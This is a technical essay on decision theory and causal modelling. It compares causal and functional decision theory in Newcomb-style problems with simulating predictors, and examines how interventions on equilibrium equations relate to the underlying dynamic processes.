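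With a suitable θ and e no greater than 2/3, any two of these three programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. The same is true of a fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length in his proofs. He expects this to matter little for FairBot but notes that it leaves open problems for PrudentBot.

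## Which copies of the computation an intervention changes

When a robot predicts itself by running copies of itself, the loop in its decision equation becomes a chain in which each copy depends only on the one inside it. The outermost copy moves the real motor. The intervention "set the robot's output to 0.9" could then refer to any one of the copies, or to all of them.

Suppose the rule is 0.2 + 0.6p and the starting guess is 0.5, so that every copy returns 0.5. The results differ depending on which copies someone sets to 0.9:

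| Copies set to 0.9 | Output of the outermost copy | Output of the copy just below it |
|---|---|---|
| only the outermost | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| only the one five levels down | 0.531 | 0.552 |
| every copy | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the second row, each level passes on 60% of the change it receives, so the top moves by 0.4 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.03. (A rule that magnifies differences, as 3p² − 2p³ does near 0.5, has the opposite effect.)

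*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* opens with a similar ambiguity from medical research. Researchers treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, and different diets changed different parts of the sum. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies which kind to raise, and setting the agent's output is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies which copies of the computation change.

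### Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs one exact copy of the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The real agent then chooses. The value of switching from two boxes to one depends on who switches:

| Who switches from two boxes to one | Change in the real agent's money |
|---|---|
| only the real agent | −$1,000 |
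| only the simulated agent | +$1,000,000 |
| both | +$999,000 |

Causal decision theory normally uses the first row, so it recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory uses the last row and recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the difference between a token and a type. A causal agent imagines changing one event, its own act, while a functional agent imagines changing what its decision procedure does wherever it runs.

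### An agent that does not know which copy it is

The middle row lets causal decision theorists recommend one box too. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that a reliable predictor would need a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. While you are deciding, you might be that copy, in which case your decision causally affects the contents of the box.

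Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out the consequences. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, taking one box instead of two is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The gains of $499,500 for each of the two copies add up to the $999,000 in the last row of the table. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't, but an agent that didn't care should choose as if it were real, and causal decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes.

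This is still an intervention on one copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that such an agent influences either its physical act or the prediction, never both at once. They also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box on heads. Agents that take one box average $750,000, and agents that take both average $251,000.

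Philosophers disagree about what probability this agent should give to being the simulation. If it counts every copy equally, the probability is 1/3, because there are on average 1.5 copies, of which 0.5 are simulated. If it first gives heads and tails equal probability and then divides the probability of tails equally between the two copies, the answer is 1/4. Taking one box is worth about $332,667 more on the first method and $249,250 more on the second. Multiplying by the average of 1.5 copies gives the true difference of $499,000 for the first method but not for the second.

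Changing one copy and changing them all can lead to different choices when the predictor runs several simulations. Neal describes one that runs three and follows the majority. If every copy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is the S-shaped rule again. The real agent's average payoff in dollars is

1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p)

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it is about 8 cents more than when p is 1. A small chance of taking both boxes helps because a single simulation that takes both can't change the majority.

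Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real and simulated agents as one person who necessarily makes the same choice. This is a good objection to setting every copy's act, but not to setting every copy's probability p, since copies with the same p can still choose differently. The calculation above finds the best p by changing it in every copy.

An agent that considers changing only one copy may do much worse. If the other copies all take both boxes, a single simulation that takes one box can't create a majority, so no copy has a reason to switch and the real agent gets $1,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the predictor works by simulation, such a causal agent could always settle on the policy with the highest average payoff, provided it counts copies by the first method. But there may be other policies it could also settle on.

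None of this applies if the predictor runs no copies. Neal also describes more realistic predictors, which sort people into categories using ordinary observations and predict from how others in each category chose. Someone facing such a predictor knows she is the real participant, and Neal recommends taking both boxes.

### Separating a decision from its rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows the distinction between one copy and all copies in a diagram. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃.

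In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from D̃ to D. Another runs from D̃ to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction P. Both D and P affect the payoff U. The two theories then maximise different quantities:

- causal decision theory: E[ U | do(D = d), observations ]
- functional decision theory: E[ U | do(D̃ = d̃) ]

Setting D cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the prediction doesn't change, whereas setting D̃ changes both the decision and the prediction. In a chain of simulations, D is the output of the outermost copy, and D̃ is the program that every copy runs.

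The extra variable also removes a loop that appears when the agent sees the prediction before acting. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and an agent takes one box if it sees that the million is missing and both if it sees the million. A predictor who fills the box exactly when it predicts that the agent will take one box is always wrong. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes one box and gets nothing, but the prediction was correct.

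An intervention on an agent's rule can be physical or logical. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents have identical source code, which a computer compiles into a working program for each of them. A physical intervention changes one agent's compiled program and leaves its twin's alone, whereas a logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere. A causal agent that chooses its rule rather than its act therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction depends physically on its rule. The same agent defects against its twin. A functional agent takes one box and cooperates with its twin.

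The same distinction applies to a self-simulating robot. If each copy passes its own code to the copy it simulates, rewriting the outermost copy's code before the simulation starts changes every copy. If all the copies load their code from a common file, rewriting the outermost copy's code changes only that copy.

The effect of an intervention also depends on who knows about it. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, study games in which some agents may learn of an intervention before choosing their rules and others may not. Suppose someone is about to set the robot's motor to run with probability 0.9. Copies that don't know this will still return 0.5. But if the inner copies know, and their job is to predict the motor correctly, they will return 0.9. Announcing an intervention on the outermost copy can therefore turn it into an intervention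 on every copy. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues require anyone measuring the causal effects of an act to assign acts in a way the predictor could not foresee.

### What setting a variable in an equilibrium equation means

The equation p = r(p) has one variable where the chain has many, so it is not obvious what do(p = 0.9) does to the chain. A theorem in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* answers the corresponding question for processes that run in discrete time steps. Let Xₜ be a list of variables at step t, with

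Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + E

The matrix A contains the strength of each influence and is a contraction. E is a list of random disturbances that do not change over time. An intervention holds some of the variables at chosen values at every time step.

The equilibrium model has one equation for each variable:

Yᵢ = (Σ Aᵢⱼ Yⱼ + Eᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ), where the sum covers every j except i

According to the theorem, for every intervention of this kind, the limit of the altered process has the same probability distribution as the solution of the model's altered equations. This also holds when a second intervention is added to the first.

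A contraction remains a contraction when some of its variables are fixed, as in Saha and colleagues' proof, so the altered process has a single limit. At that limit, each free variable satisfies Xᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼXⱼ + Eᵢ, where the sum now includes the term j = i. Subtracting AᵢᵢXᵢ from both sides and dividing by 1 − Aᵢᵢ gives the equilibrium equation.

For example, suppose a robot responds to a forecast on a screen, and the screen responds to the robot. If m is the probability that the motor runs and s is the forecast, let

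mₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.6sₜ and sₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.8mₜ

Without intervention, m and the forecast both settle at 0.5. If someone holds m at 0.9 at every step, the forecast settles at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The equilibrium equations give the same forecast when m is set to 0.9. If someone pushes m to 0.9 for only one step, the forecast jumps to 0.82, and both variables then return to 0.5. No setting of m in the equilibrium equations describes that single push.

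The paper is about processes in time, but the same mathematics applies to nested simulation, because each copy responds to the one below it as each step responds to the one before. Holding a variable fixed at every step corresponds to setting it in every copy. The theorem therefore supports reading do(p = 0.9) in a decision equation as setting p to 0.9 in every copy, since this is the change whose effects the equation gets right.

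The support depends on the rule being a contraction, which excludes both 1 − p and 3p² − 2p³. All the copies must also face the same disturbances, and there must be enough of them for the output to settle. The result extends to nonlinear contractions, although the equilibrium equations may then have no explicit formula.

The theorem also covers only a chosen set of interventions, and the match can fail if others are added. So it shows what an intervention on an equilibrium equation means, but not which intervention an agent makes when it chooses. A causal decision theorist can accept the theorem and still argue that the agent changes only the outermost copy, which the equilibrium equation does not describe separately.

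### Supposing that a function has a different output

An agent using functional decision theory must suppose that its decision function returns something other than what it actually returns, but what a function returns for a given input is a matter of logic. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

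Some ordinary quantities raise a milder version of the problem. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives the example of the average height of students in a class. Nobody can change the average without changing at least one student's height, because the heights determine it by definition. Likewise, the rule 0.2 + 0.6p determines its solution, so nobody can change the solution to 0.9 without changing the rule.

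Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises three more specific worries. The first is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent's function returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" implies that the opaque box is both empty and full. This problem can affect real programs, such as the one in Duclaux and colleagues' work that defects against every opponent.

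Second, the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent, because it would be certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and something they rule out. Schwarz's third worry is that nobody has said what else should change, including whether a function that returned a different act in this problem would still return the same acts in other problems. If it would not, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

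Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even if its falsehood turns out to be contradictory. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would differ, and people seem to do that fairly well. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) similarly treats such reasoning as a conceptual tool that may let us work out what an output would imply even if that output is impossible.

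This reply is most convincing when the agent doesn't know what it will do. But Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent is almost certain that she will take one box, and she still has to imagine taking two. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how elliptic curves would differ if Fermat's last theorem were false. The comparison makes the question seem meaningful but gives no method for answering it. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment.

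Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theory has its own impossibility problem. A causal agent facing a perfect predictor imagines taking one box and finding it empty, which means imagining that the predictor made a mistake. Schwarz denies that the theory requires anything impossible. He says that if you had taken one box, your decision function would have returned "one box", and a fallible predictor would have been wrong. This reply works for fallible predictors, but an exact simulation of a deterministic agent can differ from the agent only if something interferes with one of them.

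If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent can avoid supposing anything impossible. The unaltered program can't return a different value, but someone could override the output of the simulation, the real agent, or both. The agent can therefore compare "both copies take one box" with "both copies take two" as ordinary physical possibilities. It still needs a reason to change both together, and a functional decision theorist's reason is that they run the same function. A causal decision theorist will reject that reason, because overriding the real agent has no effect on a simulation that has already finished. If the predictor reasons about the agent without running it, there is no second copy to override, so the objection that the agent is supposing something impossible applies again.

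Changing every copy of a function can also affect people far from the decision. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having a child would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not have had her, so it recommends that she have a child. Schwarz asks why she should not suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, instead of supposing that the function has a different output. That supposition is about her rather than about mathematics, and it could be true. It would not change her father's choice, but in Newcomb's problem it would still change the prediction, as long as she supposes that she was already that kind of agent when the predictor examined her.

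## Where equilibrium and process disagree about an intervention

We can work out what an intervention does to a loop in two ways. On the equilibrium reading, we replace the equation for the chosen variable with its new value and solve the equations again. On the dynamic reading, we hold the variable at that value, run the process and see where it goes. The two readings agree if the process is a contraction, but otherwise they may disagree, even about a system that always settles without intervention.

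### When the two readings agree

Mooij and colleagues prove a more general condition for agreement, for systems that change in continuous time. Each variable Xᵢ changes at a rate fᵢ(X), so at equilibrium fᵢ(X) = 0 for every i. Each equilibrium equation keeps the label i of the variable whose rate it describes. The intervention do(Xᵢ = ξ) holds Xᵢ at ξ permanently from the start, and it replaces the equilibrium equation labelled i with Xᵢ = ξ.

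Their first theorem has two parts:

- We can alter the process and then write down its equilibrium equations, or write down the equilibrium equations and then alter those. The resulting equations are the same.
- If the altered process is stable, the altered equations have exactly one solution, and it is the state in which the process ends up.

As before, a stable process converges to the same equilibrium from every starting state (here, every state in which the held variable has its new value). The second part of the theorem follows from this. Nothing changes at the equilibrium, so it solves the equations. It is the only solution, because a process that starts at a solution stays there, so a process that started at a second solution would never reach the equilibrium. The same argument works for a process that moves in steps.

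For example, suppose two weights slide with friction along a rail between walls at 0 and 3, and three identical springs connect the walls and the weights in a row. At equilibrium each weight sits midway between its neighbours, so the weights rest at 1 and 2. If someone holds the first weight at 0.5, the equations give 1.75 for the second, and it does stop there after some damped wobbling.

A second theorem extends the result to structural causal models. It also requires each variable to settle at a single value when all the others are held fixed.

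### A stable loop that becomes unstable

The theorem requires the altered process to be stable. It isn't enough that the original process was. Consider this process, where primes mark the next step:

x′ = −0.8x + y and y′ = −x + 1.2y

We can rewrite it as x′ = 0.2x + (y − x) and y′ = 0.2y + (y − x). Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the gap y − x shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. Once the gap is negligible, x and y also shrink to about a fifth of their size at every step, so the process settles at 0 from any starting point.

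Now suppose someone holds x at 1. The equation for y becomes y = −1 + 1.2y, and its only solution is 5. Running the process gives something else:

| Step | x and y, nobody interferes | y with x held at 1, from 0 | y with x held at 1, from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −0.8, −1 | −1 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −0.36, −0.4 | −2.2 | 6.44 |
| 3 | −0.112, −0.12 | −3.64 | 6.728 |
| 4 | −0.030, −0.032 | −5.368 | 7.074 |

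The solution at 5 is repelling, because each step multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. If y starts at 0, raising x from 0 to 1 and holding it there makes y fall without limit, whereas the equilibrium reading implies that y rises to 5. On its own, y grows by a fifth at every step. Only the reaction of x keeps y under control, and holding x fixed removes that reaction.

Holding y at 1 instead gives x′ = 1 − 0.8x, which converges to about 0.556, as the equations predict. So whether the equilibrium reading is safe for this system depends on the intervention. Fisher's model of the economy likewise converged as a whole but not under every intervention.

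The standard Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey gives a more familiar case. The numbers of rabbits and wolves normally rise and fall forever. Suppose someone keeps the number of wolves at w, and the rabbits then multiply at a rate of 1 − w/10. If R is the number of rabbits, the equilibrium equation is R(1 − w/10) = 0, and R = 0 solves it for every w. The rabbits do die out with 12 wolves, but with 8 they multiply without limit. Mooij and colleagues write that the rabbits die out unless the number of wolves is exactly right, but the rabbits die out only when there are too many wolves. *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, a later paper that Mooij co-wrote, gives the correct account, in which there is no equilibrium when there are too few wolves.

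### An equilibrium that depends on the starting amounts

Some systems always settle, but where they settle depends on where they began. The main example in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* is a common chemical reaction. An enzyme E binds to a substance S to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or turns into a product P and the free enzyme. More S flows in at a constant rate, and P drains away. If every rate constant is 1, the concentrations change at these rates:

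- S: 1 − SE + C
- E: 2C − SE
- C: SE − 2C
- P: C − P

Setting the rates to zero gives C = 1, P = 1 and SE = 2, but doesn't determine S and E individually. S could be 2 and E 1, or the other way round, depending on the amount of enzyme at the start. Each enzyme molecule is either free or bound, so E + C never changes. The reaction settles with E = 1 and S = 2 if E + C starts at 2, and with E = 2 and S = 1 if it starts at 3.

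The paper proves that no structural causal model with these four variables can capture this behaviour completely. If someone holds E, C and P fixed, S settles at (1 + C)/E, so any correct model must contain the equation S = (1 + C)/E. Similar experiments determine the other three equations, E = 2C/S, C = SE/2 and P = C, leaving nothing in the model to choose. But none of the four equations includes the starting amounts, and together they allow every S and E with SE = 2.

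The paper therefore proposes causal constraints models. A constraint is an equation together with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For instance, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. An ordinary structural equation is the special case that holds unless someone sets its own variable. The enzyme model needs two further constraints:

- E + C keeps its starting value unless someone sets E or C.
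- S − E keeps its starting value if someone sets C but neither S nor E.

With these additions, the model has exactly one solution under every intervention for which the reaction settles, and none when it doesn't. The results depend on the intervention in ways that would be hard to guess:

| Intervention | Starting total of enzyme 2 | Starting total of enzyme 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | S = 2, E = 1, C = 1 | S = 1, E = 2, C = 1 |
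| hold E at 1 | S = 2, C = 1 | S = 2, C = 1 |
| hold S at 2 | E = 1, C = 1 | E = 1.5, C = 1.5 |
| hold C at 2 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

Holding E fixed makes S independent of the starting amounts. Holding S fixed makes C depend on them, which it didn't before. If someone holds C at 2, S − E falls by 1 per unit of time forever.

By a further theorem, every system of differential equations with well-defined solutions has a causal constraints model. This tells us little, because the general construction just runs the process under each intervention and records where it ends up. The models are informative when, as here, a conservation law supplies the constraints. They also have no graph yet, so a reader can't easily see which variables influence which.

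A starting guess seems to play the same part as the starting amount of enzyme, though this is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss agents. When Bob predicts his leap across the chasm, every probability is a solution, and each level of self-simulation passes the guess on unchanged, just as the reaction preserves the total amount of enzyme. Adding the constraint "p equals the starting guess" therefore completes the equation.

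An intervention can also make the result depend on the starting guess. The rule 0.2 + 0.6p amounts to following a fair coin 40% of the time and the copy 60% of the time, and the effect of its starting guess fades with repeated simulation. If an intervention removes the coin, the robot always follows its copy, and the starting guess determines the result. The S-shaped rule 3p² − 2p³ fits the comparison less well because it has no conserved quantity. The extra constraint could only list which guesses lead to which solution, as the general construction does.

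### A gas under a piston

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than a missing constraint. Researchers often build a causal model from a system at equilibrium and then use it to predict the effects of interventions. This amounts to letting the system settle before intervening, but in reality the intervention comes first, and then the system settles or fails to. Dash shows that the order can matter.

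The example is a gas in a cylinder under a movable piston with a weight on top. A heat bath controls the temperature. At equilibrium, the gas pushes up on the piston with a force equal to the weight. The pressure is that force divided by the piston's area, and the pressure and temperature determine the piston's height. If the weight is 2, the area is 1, and pressure times height is 12 at the current temperature, then the pressure is 2 and the height is 6.

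Now someone pins the piston at a height of 4. In the equilibrium model, no other variable depends on height, so the pressure stays at 2. In fact, the pressure rises to 12/4 = 3. If someone then doubles the weight, the model predicts a pressure of 4, but the pins carry the extra load and the pressure stays at 3.

A coarser model with only weight, temperature and height correctly predicts the effect of pinning. Adding force and pressure makes the model wrong about pinning, even though both are correct intermediate steps. Dash finds this disturbing because modellers are used to moving freely between levels of detail.

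The other intervention has a worse result. In the equilibrium model, a larger force on the underside of the piston means a higher pressure and so a lower piston. To lower the piston, someone might therefore raise a platform inside the cylinder and use it to push the piston up with a force of 3. The model predicts a height of 4, but the weight is only 2, so the piston accelerates upwards and out of the cylinder. Dash asks the reader to imagine that the height was the level of cancer in a group of patients. A treatment chosen from the equilibrium model would then raise the level it was meant to lower.

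We know the physics of a gas, so we would not make this mistake. But Dash's simulations suggest that a standard algorithm for learning causal graphs tends to recover the equilibrium model from data collected after the gas has settled.

Dash also gives a warning sign to look for in a model of the full process, which is a variable that doesn't influence its own rate of change (or, for the piston, its own acceleration). Such a variable cannot settle. The piston's height normally influences its acceleration through the pressure and the force, but the platform cuts that path. Self-influence doesn't guarantee stability. In the example with x and y, y still influences its own next value after someone holds x fixed, but it diverges anyway.

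### Putting the pin in and taking it out

Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, replies that we should expect the order to matter, because holding a variable fixed and letting go of it are different physical actions that bring the gas to different equilibria. Each model is correct for its own situation. When the pin is in, volume and temperature determine pressure. When the pin is out, the weight fixes the pressure at equilibrium, and pressure and temperature determine volume.

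The movable-piston model can't predict what happens when someone inserts the pin, and the fixed-volume model can't predict what happens when someone removes it. On Weinberger's view, rejecting only the movable-piston model is therefore arbitrary. The fixed-volume model's failure is easy to miss because causal modelling has a standard symbol, do, for holding a variable fixed but none for releasing one in an equilibrium model.

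Weinberger also distinguishes a "shock", which disturbs a variable and then releases it, from a "clamp", which holds it indefinitely. After a shock, the gas returns to its old equilibrium. Dash introduces interventions as shocks but models them as clamps, which may be why the result looks like a paradox.

This defence faces a difficulty, because it is unclear whether anyone can set the pressure while the piston is free to move. Adding a weight pushes on the top of the piston, and the pressure changes only because the volume changes first. Weinberger answers that at equilibrium the weight fixes the pressure whatever the temperature, while the volume still varies with the temperature, which makes volume the effect. Weinberger accepts that the argument relies on a less common notion of intervention, in which intervening changes how strongly one variable depends on another, and that its relation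 to the usual notion needs more work.

The reply seems right about the pin, but it does not cover all of Dash's case. When the platform pushes with a force of 3, no equilibrium exists, so there is no second equilibrium model to compare with the first. Weinberger also grants that an equilibrium model does not show which variables are unsafe to hold, so someone who has only that model and wants to act on it still needs Dash's warning.

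### Which equation belongs to which variable

Dash's result looks as though it contradicts the first theorem of Mooij and colleagues, according to which the order makes no difference. The labels explain how both can be right. The settled gas obeys three equations, where F is the force on the underside of the piston, P the pressure and H the height:

| Equation at equilibrium | Variable whose behaviour it came from | Variable it determines in Dash's equilibrium model |
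|---|---|---|
| F = 2 (the weight) | H | F |
| F = P (the area is 1) | F | P |
| PH = 12 | P | H |

The first equation, F = 2, comes from the piston's motion, which stops when the forces balance, so its original label is H. Dash's procedure drops that label and matches equations to variables afresh. If someone then pins H at 4, the new matching deletes PH = 12 and leaves the pressure at 2. Under the original labels, pinning H deletes F = 2 instead, which leaves P = 3 and F = 3, as in the real cylinder. The original labels also give the right result for the platform. Setting F to 3 deletes F = P but keeps F = 2, which contradicts F = 3, so no equilibrium exists.

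Dash's procedure comes from Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon, who called the graph it produces a causal graph. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) shows that this graph describes which variables are statistically independent of which others, but that in general we can't read the effects of interventions off it.

They use Iwasaki and Simon's example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. When the water level is steady, the outflow equals the inflow, the pressure is whatever drives that much water through the drain, and the level is whatever produces that pressure. The graph therefore runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to level. If the bathtub is moved to the moon, the weaker gravity changes how the water produces pressure. Yet once the water has settled again, the pressure and the outflow are the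 same as before, and only the level has changed, to about six times its earlier height.

Blom and colleagues use a different graph, with a node for each equation as well as each variable. Gravity appears in the equation for pressure, and the only path from that equation leads to the level. Their analysis and the first theorem of Mooij and colleagues together suggest that the labelled equations are the same whether the intervention comes before or after equilibration, but the graph derived from them is not. (The piston calculation illustrates this diagnosis but is not theirs.) Weinberger objects that Blom and colleagues go too far by denying a causal meaning to both the equilibrium graphs and the dynamic ones.

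Keeping the labels produces the right altered equations, but it doesn't show that the process reaches their solution, which the equilibrium reading also requires. The equations for x and y, for example, had the right labels from the start and still gave 5.

### Different processes with the same snapshots

Someone who sees a system only after it has settled can't check whether it would remain stable under an intervention. Recent work deals with this by assuming a particular process. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) studies groups of variables that settle together at random values, where hidden common causes may affect several groups at once. The process inside a group matters for predicting the effects of interventions, but not for predicting what we would observe without interfering.

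Teh and colleagues assume that each group behaves like a Gibbs sampler, a procedure that redraws each variable in turn at random, given the current values of the others. An intervention holds some variables fixed while the sampler goes on redrawing the rest. Within the group, this gives the same result as selecting the cases where the held variables happened to have those values. They can therefore represent an intervention by changing the edges of a graph. They point out that other processes can give different answers, and that without their assumption there may be no equilibrium after the intervention.

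A ball in a bowl shows how much the answers can differ. Friction slows the ball and small random kicks keep it moving. In a simple version of this system, the ball's position and velocity are statistically independent at equilibrium. A Gibbs sampler with the same distribution would redraw the position without regard to the velocity, so holding the velocity at 1 would not affect the position. But a real ball held at that velocity would leave the bowl. Because both processes have the same equilibrium distribution, we could not distinguish them from snapshots, however many we collected.

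### Levels of simulation instead of moments in time

None of these papers is about an agent that simulates itself, and a computation's result need not depend on how the computation unfolds in time. So it isn't obvious which of their lessons apply to a decision equation.

The lesson about labels doesn't involve time, so it carries over directly. Suppose a robot acts with probability a = 0.2 + 0.6p when it predicts p, and a correct predictor supplies p = a. If someone changes the forecast to 0.9, the first equation still holds and the robot acts with probability 0.74. If someone forces the motor to run with probability 0.9, the second equation still holds and the forecast is 0.9. The shorter equation p = 0.2 + 0.6p has the same solution but can't distinguish these interventions. Rearranging the first equation to p = (a − 0.2)/0.6 is valid, but using it to find the forecast when a is forced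 to 0.9 gives about 1.17, which isn't a probability.

The lesson about stability carries over if the agent really does run copies of itself, with depth in the place of time. For example, let a robot with two motors turn them on with probabilities p and q, and let it respond to its copy's values by

p′ = 0.4 − 0.8p + q and q′ = 0.4 − p + 1.2q

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. This is the process for x and y again, rescaled so that it settles at p = q = 0.5. The limits can't widen the gap between p and q, so it still shrinks to a fifth or less at each level, and the starting guess washes out.

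Suppose someone now sets p to 0.55 in every copy. The equation for q becomes q = 1.2q − 0.15, subject to the limits, and it has three solutions, at 0, 0.75 and 1. From a guess of 0.5, self-simulation gives 0.45, 0.39 and 0.318 at the first three depths and reaches 0 at depth 7. Any guess above 0.75 leads to 1. The robot's guess made no difference before the intervention, but now it determines what the robot does.

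Setting p in every copy corresponds to Weinberger's clamp, and setting it in a single copy far below the top corresponds to Weinberger's shock, whose effect fades toward the top. Releasing the clamp means holding p in the lower copies and leaving the upper ones free. The outputs then return to 0.5 if there are enough free copies.

The comparison fails when the robot runs the program again. After someone removes the pin, a gas continues from its current state, and so does the enzyme reaction. A new run of the simulation starts again from the programmer's guess unless the program stores its output.

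An agent may also solve its decision equation by searching instead of simulating itself. With p set to 0.55, bisecting the range from 0.6 to 0.9 gives q = 0.75 on the first step. This is the only solution that self-simulation can't reach unless it starts there. The steps of the search are not levels of self-simulation, so this agent has no reason to avoid 0.75 just because it is repelling.
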